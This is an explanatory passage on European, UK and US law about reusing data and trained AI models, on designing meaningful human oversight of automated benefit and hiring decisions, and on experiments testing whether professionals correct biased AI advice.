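Legislators have begun to relax the rule. In 2025, the UK replaced Article 6(4) of its version of the GDPR with a new Article 8A, which contains similar factors, as the Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* sets out. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, an organisation no longer needs the usual assessment if it meets certain conditions, one of which is detecting crime. Subletting social housing without permission can be an offence in England, so a housing office looking for subletting there might have a better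 case if it could show that it needed the list.

The EU is also considering changes, in a proposal separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. In October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position meant to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose political groups were far apart earlier that month (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argued in March that the Commission's proposal would weaken purpose limitation by making it easier for organisations to present the reuse of data as AI development or scientific research. A list of named tenants for eviction checks would not easily fit either label, but a company that wanted to train its next product on the tenants' records would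 have more to gain from this change.

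## Limiting the reuse of trained models

The GDPR's limits on purpose apply to personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person, but not to anonymous data, which can include a trained model. A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until they capture patterns in the data. If nobody can recover information about individuals from the weights, the GDPR does not stop the model's owner from selling the model or using it for a different purpose.

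### From the clinic to the job interview

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, describe an example in which psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings to researchers at a public university hospital to help improve diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the data and train a model that detects depression from speech. In the version on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's project page, the model ends up with a company that builds software for evaluating job interviews.

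The company could also obtain the anonymised dataset and train its own model. The GDPR would not prevent either transfer. The paper notes that UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' health data, has shared anonymised data with insurers.

The GDPR applies again when the company runs an applicant's voice through the model, because the result is personal data about that applicant. But the promise made to the patients does not cover the applicant, who was not in the study. The company can ask for consent, which someone who needs the job can hardly refuse. Consent given under such pressure may be invalid, but the applicant would have to know about the model to challenge it. Finding out could be difficult if the model is part of a larger scoring system that never displays a diagnosis.

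This would be an ethical harm, since a more accurate model would only pick out more applicants with depression. It would wrong the applicants, whom the company would judge on an illness they chose not to mention, and the patients, who gave their data to help people like themselves.

### A purpose that stays with the model

The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose that a model be trained, used or transferred only for the purposes for which its training data was collected.

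1. Before training, the developer finds out why the data were originally collected, even if they are now anonymous. A developer who cannot show this may not use them.
2. The developer states a purpose for the model that matches the purpose of the data.
3. The developer assesses what other people could do with the model, including uses that the developer does not intend.
4. If these include high-risk uses, such as recruitment, the developer registers the model with an authority, which lists it in a public database. Exceptionally large models and powerful open ones would normally have to be registered too.
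5. Everyone who later uses, modifies or passes on the model must keep to its purpose.
6. The authority checks that later uses fit the registered purpose.

The hospital might state its purpose as diagnosing and treating psychiatric illness. It could share the model with another hospital, but selling it to the interview company would break the rule, and so would the company's use of it. The authors suggest giving the supervisory role to the European Commission's AI Office and recording purposes in the database that the AI Act creates for high-risk systems. In a 2025 talk, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff said they planned to develop criteria for deciding which models to register, monitor or restrict.

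The authors do not make it entirely clear how closely the purposes must match. Their main definition allows only the original purposes, but elsewhere they accept compatible ones. They also criticise the GDPR's compatibility factors as "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". If their own rule relied on compatibility, it would be about as vague, although an outside authority would at least check the result for registered models.

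The authors compare the aims of the two kinds of purpose limitation.

| Aim | Purpose limitation for personal data | Purpose limitation for models |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Whoever collects the data must keep to the purpose and tell later recipients what it is | Whoever trains, changes or reuses a model must keep to its purpose, even if it contains no personal data |
| Supervision | Authorities can check how organisations handle personal data | Authorities can also check anonymous datasets and models, and a register gives them an overview |
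| Limiting harm | Gives people control over data about themselves | Protects anyone to whom somebody might apply the model, and society at large |

The two differ most in whom they protect. A patient can decide whether to take part in the study, but the resulting model works on anyone's recorded voice. Giving patients more control over their data would therefore not protect job applicants. The authors want the law to regulate the possession and circulation of such models as well as each use. They argue that the ability to infer private facts about almost anyone is a form of power, and that people subject to it can rarely defend themselves case by case.

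### Four hard cases

General-purpose models fit the proposal badly. Their providers train them on text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons, so under the strict definition the model may have no lawful purpose. If the provider could state the purpose as "generating text", almost every use would comply. A workable compromise would be a legally binding list of excluded uses, similar to a provider's usage policy. The provider would be responsible for the list, and each company that builds on the model would be responsible for its own product. As with usage policies, many breaches would become known only through complaints.

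For openly published weights, the proposal makes everyone who downloads the model responsible for keeping to its purpose. A developer whose assessment finds a possible high-risk use must wait for the authority's permission to publish. The authority could instead require "hosted access", where the model stays on the developer's computers and other people send it requests. The developer would then be responsible for admitting only suitable users, and independent researchers could still test the model. Once the weights are public, however, the interview company can download them and run them privately. A regulator with inspection powers would be more likely to discover this than a volunteer developer trying to enforce a licence, but the regulator would need a reason to inspect that company.

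Suppose the interview company fine-tunes the depression detector, training it further on recordings of its own staff, and calls the output a "resilience score". The proposed rule covers indirect reuse, so the fine-tuned copy keeps the original purpose and the company is in breach. The company must also account for the purpose of the new recordings. An inspector with both sets of weights might be able to see that they were related, but this would be much harder if the company had trained a new model from scratch to imitate the old one's answers.

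The depression detector could also be sold in a bankruptcy, for example if the researchers founded a start-up that failed and the administrator sold its assets to the highest bidder. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that misuse may come years later, after a merger or takeover. Under their proposal, the administrator could sell the model only for its original purpose, and the buyer would be responsible for keeping to it. An improper sale would be relatively easy to discover, because it leaves documents that the authority can compare with the register. The restriction would probably lower the price, giving creditors a reason to oppose it.

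### What European regulators say about training

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, sets out a test for companies' claims that a model is anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. The national authority must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and it decides each case separately based on the developer's documentation.

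Most developers that train on personal data without asking for consent rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal bases. The EDPB requires this interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real. It gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example. The developer must also show that it needs the data and that its interest is not outweighed by the rights of the people whose data it uses. This assessment should consider what those people could reasonably expect, including how others might later use the model.

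The opinion also deals with models that developers trained on data they had no right to use. If the model still contains personal data and the same developer runs it, the authority decides case by case whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company runs the model, it should have checked the source of the data and whether a court or authority had found a breach. But if the developer has genuinely anonymised the model, the original breach should not affect its later operation.

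That last answer confirms the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. Even if the hospital had taken the recordings without permission, it could anonymise the model and sell it. The interview company would then have to justify only its own handling of applicants' data. The authorities could still act against the hospital. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits and erasure of unlawfully processed data among their options.

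In November 2025, the Commission proposed a GDPR rule that would recognise AI development and operation as a possible legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh the interests on both sides and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the rule. Member states also rejected it at first, according to Agence Europe's April 2026 report *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but their October negotiating position includes a version as Article 88bis.

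KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that this version keeps the weighing of interests and the right to object. Training data may include health data and other sensitive information only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. But the privacy group noyb argues in *AI*, a statement on the vote, that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. The European Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

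Article 88bis concerns whether a company may use personal data to develop and run AI. It would not tie an anonymous model to the purpose of its training data. Another part of the member states' position could widen the gap, because data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The interview company might then be able to train on patients' coded records without the GDPR applying to it, though the hospital would still need a lawful reason to share them.

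### Ordering a company to delete a model

In the United States, the FTC has made companies destroy models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but it turned the feature on automatically for everyone outside the EU and three US states, and those users could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC also alleged that the company used faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology for business customers.

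Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Everalbum had to delete the photographs from closed accounts and any face recognition data for which users had not given consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. Skadden (2021) calls the requirement to delete algorithms a first for the FTC, whose earlier settlements had let companies such as Facebook keep algorithms built with misused data. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes a statement in which the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, compared the remedy to making a company give up money it had earned by deception.

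In March 2022, the FTC and the Justice Department announced a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had allegedly marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without their parents' permission. They had to delete this information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a penalty of $1.5 million.

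Regulators rely heavily on a company's word that it has complied with such orders. The FTC required Everalbum to provide sworn statements confirming the deletions. The Ever app had already closed in August 2020, but the company's face recognition business continued under the name Paravision. In a compliance report, Paravision said the images it collected for product development came only from public datasets, consenting employees and third parties under contract. The risk of further penalties for lying in such a document gives a company a reason to comply, but the document cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the old model or used it to build the new one.

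Deletion can also destroy a great deal of lawful work. Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" would cover a model trained on a million licensed photographs and one that the company should not have used. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data while keeping the rest of the model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without those data. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the probabilities of ending up with various models. For every set B of possible models, the method must satisfy

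P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in B) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically identical, and researchers call this exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11.

Measuring this directly is too expensive for large models, so developers use substitutes, such as attacks that test whether a particular record was in the training data. If an attack fails, the record's influence may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak to detect it. Marino and colleagues also note that it is legally unsettled whether a provider who corrects a faulty dataset must remove its effect from models already trained on it.

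Even if unlearning perfectly removed one patient's data from the depression detector, the model could still detect depression in a job applicant. Unlearning therefore cannot replace a restriction on how people use the model.

### Objections to the proposal

The objection that purpose limitation hinders unexpected discoveries applies to models too. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research, because people are more willing to volunteer data if they trust that it will be used for the purpose they agreed to. They would not extend the AI Act's duties to research projects, and would have a research model's purpose registered and limited only after training. They do not measure how much trust the rule would preserve or how many useful projects it would prevent. The rule would probably be hardest on researchers who combine many old datasets, since they would have to establish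 why each was collected and might find no record.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The paper calls the GDPR's rule on purposes "rather toothless" in practice, partly because authorities do not enforce it, and the paper's own rule would require authorities to trace models as well as data. It proposes mandatory registration and, for risky models, hosted access. Because a model's stated purpose would be public, these measures would make it harder for a hospital or an established company to sell the model for the wrong purpose, but they would do much less to stop a company that quietly obtained a copy.

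The proposal also overlaps with rules on the use of AI, such as the AI Act's duties for high-risk recruitment tools. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the Act does not treat the sale or transfer of a model as a risk in itself. They add that it requires providers of high-risk systems to be open about why their data were originally collected, but does not require the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The final text of the Act, which was not yet public when they wrote, does not require this either.

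The interview company could also avoid the purpose rule by paying volunteers for recordings to train a model that screens job applicants. The data and the model would then have the same purpose, but the applicants would be no better off. Protecting them requires a ban on the screening itself, wherever the model came from. But that ban would do little for the hospital's patients, because the hospital could still sell its model to an advertiser, a dating service or any other buyer whose use legislators had not thought to prohibit.

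## Designing human oversight

Even a permitted use of suitable data can wrong people if nobody considers their individual cases. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system at annual renewal to recommend whether to continue a tenant's housing benefit. The system recommends stopping one woman's benefit because she missed two appointments and returned a form late. The record is accurate, but she was in hospital at the time.

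An official who reads a person's file can find out why she missed appointments and, if the rules leave room for discretion, excuse a late form. The person affected can ask for reasons and reply to them, and a named person has to answer for the decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find similar arguments in the academic literature, namely that people can correct a system's bias and errors, can be held liable when a system cannot, and can show empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that the student may be caring for siblings at home, and extends a deadline. This requires the freedom to have the conversation and change the deadline, which a reviewer given only a score and two buttons does not have.

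Mercy can make decisions less consistent, since an official may excuse one claimant's late form but not another's when both give the same explanation. It helps if officials write down their reasons, because the office can then compare them.

Human oversight cannot fix an AI system whose purpose is wrong. If a system infers depression from job applicants' voices, a reviewer who checks its results repeats the intrusion. The reviewer could protect applicants only by rejecting every result, and no company would employ someone to do that. Review may even help the practice continue by making it look respectable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar concern among critics that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems.

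### The legal standards

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

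In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. The French authority, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the suspensions had a significant effect because drivers cannot earn money through a blocked account. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a spokesperson said Uber's policies include human reviews.

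An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The agency then has duties under Article 22, even if an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

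The EU AI Act sets a different standard for high-risk systems, which will include the benefits office's system from December 2027. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

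- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifying how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. An office could therefore appoint a well-trained official without specifying how much time the official should spend on each claimant.

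The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

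An organisation that fails the UK test can usually still make the decision if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Public Law Project, a campaigning charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are involved. Decisions based on health data, for example, still face tighter restrictions.

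The UK's data protection regulator explains the test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, the person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
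- take account of the relevant data and factors.

These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. In one of the regulator's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

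Many employers seem to overestimate how much humans are involved in their recruitment decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that employers often told the regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details may change.

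The 2025 Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never opened the file.

### Approving each decision or supervising the system

Baum and Laux distinguish two positions a person can have in a decision process. In the first, usually called "human in the loop", the process cannot produce a decision without the person. In the second, "human on the loop", the process runs by itself, but the person can change or stop it. The difference can be hard to see from outside. An influential scale of automation puts a system that waits for approval at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, as if the second were only slightly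 more automated.

The benefits office could arrange oversight in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Does each decision need a person? | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| An official must approve every decision before it takes effect | Yes | That claimant's decision |
| The decision takes effect after five days unless an official objects | No | That claimant's decision, if the official looks in time |
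| An official studies last month's decisions | No | The system's later decisions |
| An official sets limits in advance, such as never stopping the benefit of someone in hospital | No | The range of decisions the system can make |

Article 22 of the GDPR is usually read as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's oversight duty instead requires a person who can intervene when needed, and that this may protect people better. An official who has to approve every case can do so without thinking. Effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone with the preparation, information and authority to intervene. That person can also notice patterns that an official working through one file at a time might miss, such as the system repeatedly recommending cuts for people who have been in hospital.

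A good supervisor is better than a careless approver, as the argument shows, but supervisors can be careless too. For some ethical harms, even a good supervisor is not enough. If the woman in hospital is owed human consideration of her case, a supervisor watching a dashboard does not provide it unless they open her file. The UK regulator's view of spot checks supports this. The benefits office therefore needs an official to decide each serious case and a supervisor to look for patterns across them.

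One person can do both jobs, but Baum and Laux warn that this creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more likely. An official who has approved 200 cuts this month is not the best person to judge whether the system recommends too many. If the office must combine the roles, it can have someone at another level check the overall results, or show officials where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

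*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight arrangements by how much a person can contribute to the result. It models each arrangement mathematically as a computer that can consult an outside source, the human. In the simplest arrangement, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, like a driver who must accept or reject a single route. In the next, the machine offers several routes and the driver chooses one. In the most involved, the driver and machine plan the journey together by exchanging questions and answers.

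The authors think this last arrangement could be the safest, because people use their judgement at many points and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. In the benefits office, the official could tell the system about the hospital stay and ask it to reassess the claim. But the more often the two exchange information, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result. The office can reduce this problem by logging each exchange, but someone would need time to read the log.

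### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. They derive these four conditions from what it takes to prevent a harm: someone has to be able to act, know when and how to act, manage to do it and want to.

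A reviewer's power depends mainly on her authority. The reviewer in the benefits office should be able to continue a payment on her own signature, before the money stops. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default. An override is close to a pseudo-option if it needs a manager's approval while accepting the recommendation takes only a click. The office should also record the reason for each override so that the system does not repeat the same recommendation next month.

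To know the relevant facts, the reviewer needs the claimant's file, the claimant's own account, the main factors behind the recommendation and the data that went into the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that the oversight abilities in Article 14 include interpreting the output but do not mention the input. In the hospital case, the output follows logically from the records, so the reviewer can discover the problem only by asking what the records leave out.

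The order in which a reviewer sees information matters, because a recommendation can influence how she reads everything after it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could form their own view before seeing the system's output, although people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first. Baum and Laux describe a slower form of influence, in which a doctor who has worked with a warning system for years may come to see danger as the system represents it, even when overriding it. A benefits office could give its reviewers some cases without recommendations, so that they keep practising their own judgement.

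Self-control depends on time and working conditions as well as character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Shorter shifts, varied work and a manageable caseload are more likely to help than telling that person to concentrate.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to focus on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the system reached its results, contribute meaningfully and have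 contact with other reviewers. The workshops explored what people need to do the job well and stay motivated, so they do not show that the preferred approaches catch more errors. A claimant whose benefit is at risk may want a full review even if the reviewer finds it tedious.

Reviewers' intentions depend partly on their incentives. If the office rates reviewers by how many cases they close, it rewards them for accepting recommendations. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must pick only the best candidates but also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them, which may mean inviting people with lower scores. Accountability can also have the wrong effect, because a reviewer who must write a report on every override, but not on every acceptance, has a reason to accept. The benefits office could ask for a short reason in both cases.

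Training can support all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at finding them. To prepare reviewers for ethical harms, the practice cases should also include accurate recommendations that a fair official would reject, like the one about the woman in hospital. Otherwise reviewers may learn to check only whether the system's facts are right.

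The conditions have no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" power and knowledge vague because different uses need different amounts. They also acknowledge that some links between working conditions and effective oversight still need empirical research. Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrongs have had mixed results. Green, a critic of oversight requirements, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do it.

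There is also a question about what counts as effective. Sterz and colleagues take reducing risk as the main aim. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits;
- detecting bad outputs and overriding them;
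- combining human and machine judgement so that the result is better than either alone.

A deployer that measured only wrong decisions could meet all of these aims and still leave claimants without reasons or a hearing. Deployers should therefore count a decision made without a hearing as a harm, even when the outcome is correct.

### Calculating the workload

An organisation can check in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose the benefits office has ten reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for this work, and 12,000 renewals a month. The reviewers have 1,200 hours between them, which leaves 6 minutes a case.

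The office then times a few experienced officials and finds that a fair review takes 25 minutes, including reading the claimant's explanation and writing a reason. In 72,000 minutes, the reviewers can review 2,880 cases properly, or 24% of the total. Reviewing all of them would take 5,000 hours a month. If the office still requires a signature on every case, most signatures will be little evidence that anyone considered the claim.

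It has four options. For the third, suppose the system recommends stopping 2,400 of the 12,000 benefits.

| Option | What the office does | Reviewers needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases | Renews benefits every two years, halving the caseload to 6,000 | 21 | Some people keep a benefit for longer after they stop qualifying |
| More staff | Reviews all 12,000 cases | 42 | Cost |
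| Selective review | Reviews all 2,400 recommendations to stop, plus 480 of the others chosen at random | 10 | Nobody reviews the other 9,120 |
| No automated decision | Lets each benefit continue until an official has decided the case | 10 for 2,880 cases a month | A growing backlog |

Selective review gives a full reading to everyone who might lose money. The random sample could reveal whether the system wrongly continues payments, which matters to claimants too if the office later demands the money back. But the 9,120 unread cases remain solely automated decisions. Granting a benefit also has legal effects, so in the EU the office would need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as a law authorising the decisions. In the UK, it would need to provide the required safeguards and, if the system uses health data, meet the stricter conditions.

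The way cases are selected for review also needs checking. If the office reviews only the cases in which the system is least certain, it will miss unfair decisions made with high confidence. The woman in hospital might be missed, because two missed appointments and a late form look like a clear case.

The last option puts the burden of delay on the office instead of the claimant. It is the right choice if stopping a benefit could do serious harm and the office cannot provide a fair review. Removing the system does not make the files quicker to read, so the office would still have to hire staff or reduce the number of renewals.

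The same calculation could have exposed a problem with Robodebt. Reviewing its 20,000 notices a week at 25 minutes each would have taken more than 8,300 hours, the work of about 300 people working the benefits office's hours. A department that planned to send so many notices with far fewer reviewers would have known it could not consider them individually.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision goes wrong, the reviewer's name is usually on it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this reviewer a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Chiodo and colleagues explain that this can keep a faulty system in use, because the organisation can replace the reviewer and change nothing else.

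Suppose a reviewer with six minutes per case approves the cut to the woman's benefit, and she is evicted. The office could truthfully say that a trained official made the decision and had full authority to reject the recommendation. But the reviewer had no time to find out about the hospital stay. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The reviewer lacked the knowledge, and whoever set the caseload could have foreseen this.

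There is good reason to want a person who can be held liable for an AI system's harms, because the system cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Human oversight can provide that person, but if the organisation chooses them because they are available to blame, it has little incentive to fix what went wrong. Liability deters best when it falls on those who could have prevented the harm, and they often work several levels above the reviewer.

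Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human involvement into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the human-machine interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one of the five covers the reviewer's own failings, such as fatigue, bias or a lack of courage. Investigators who begin with the other four are less likely to blame only the reviewer, and even fatigue may result from a badly designed shift.

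Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight deliberately and divide it between people with clear responsibilities. They propose at least three layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns and the system's design, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. The benefits office could assign the work as follows.

| Person | What they control | What they answer for |
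|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether one claimant's benefit stops | Reading the file and giving an honest reason |
| Team manager | Caseloads, shifts and performance targets | Giving reviewers enough time |
| Systems analyst | Settings and requests for changes | Finding patterns, such as repeated cuts for hospital patients |
| Compliance officer | Orders to correct or suspend the system | Checking that reviews are genuine and lawful |
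| Head of the office | Budget, policy and whether to use the system | The aim, and any decision to continue after a warning |
| Provider | Design, instructions and updates | Defects and limitations it failed to disclose |

The table assigns responsibility fairly only if people actually have the powers listed in the middle column. If the compliance officer cannot suspend the system, she becomes another crumple zone, blamed for harm she had no power to stop. The office should therefore write these powers into job descriptions and its contract with the provider before it switches the system on.

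Reviewers also need a way to refuse a case they cannot judge. The benefits office could let them return a file marked "not enough time" or "not enough information" without harming their performance rating, and keep paying the benefit until somebody has considered the case. The team manager would have to record what happened to each returned file. If the number of returned files kept growing, the head of the office would have written notice that the arrangement was failing, and could not later claim that the reviewers had been free to decide for themselves.

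## Experiments on human reviewers

A reviewer with enough time, information and authority may still accept bad advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers give some people a biased or inaccurate AI system, give others a fair one or none, and compare the groups' decisions.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals.

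The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to serve as applicants, and measured their performance on two tasks. In one, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" version did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

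Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire for the sums or to lend to. The screen showed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third used the fair AI and a third used the generic AI. Those with an AI also saw its grades for each applicant. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

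The generic AI performed better, as the table shows, but it marked people down for being women or Italian. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers would stop an ethical harm even when the AI predicted well.

| Who chose the applicants | Average repayment on a 100-point loan | Average number of correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109 | 59 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107 | 60 |
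| Professionals with the generic AI | 110 | 60 |
| The fair AI, if always followed | 115 | 61 |
| The generic AI, if always followed | 120 | 65 |

The figures for the two AIs probably overstate their performance, since the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Still, the professionals who decided alone did no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results.

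The professionals mostly ignored the AI's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair and the generic AI about equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues write more loosely in a conference abstract that people followed AI advice in 55% of cases, but in the full report that figure applies to the strongest recommendations.

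The professionals ignored most of the AI's advice, but this did not protect applicants from discrimination. Without an AI, they slightly favoured women. The report's regression implies that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This preference disappeared among users of the fair AI. Men who used the generic AI favoured male applicants instead, while the preferences of women who used it changed less. The researchers' accounts of the generic AI's overall effect differ. The peer-reviewed article, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, finds that it led to discrimination against women, whereas in one passage the full report finds only that it reduced the discrimination against men.

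The results on nationality are clearer. Professionals who used the generic AI chose Italians less often. The fair AI did not worsen the bias against Italians, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans.

An override corrects discrimination only if the reviewer intends it to. These professionals rejected a lot of advice, but they did so because of their own views about income, interviews or nationality. The generic AI's bias towards Germans still changed some of their choices.

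### What the professionals said

Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews of about an hour, and seven of them joined group workshops. Their views help explain the results but may not be typical, because the participants were volunteers.

Many of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer. Some were prepared to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and one remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". This is a serious problem for oversight, because employers usually buy AI systems to serve their own interests, and a loyal reviewer has no reason to object if a system discriminates profitably. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, and few of them seem to have had such guidance at work.

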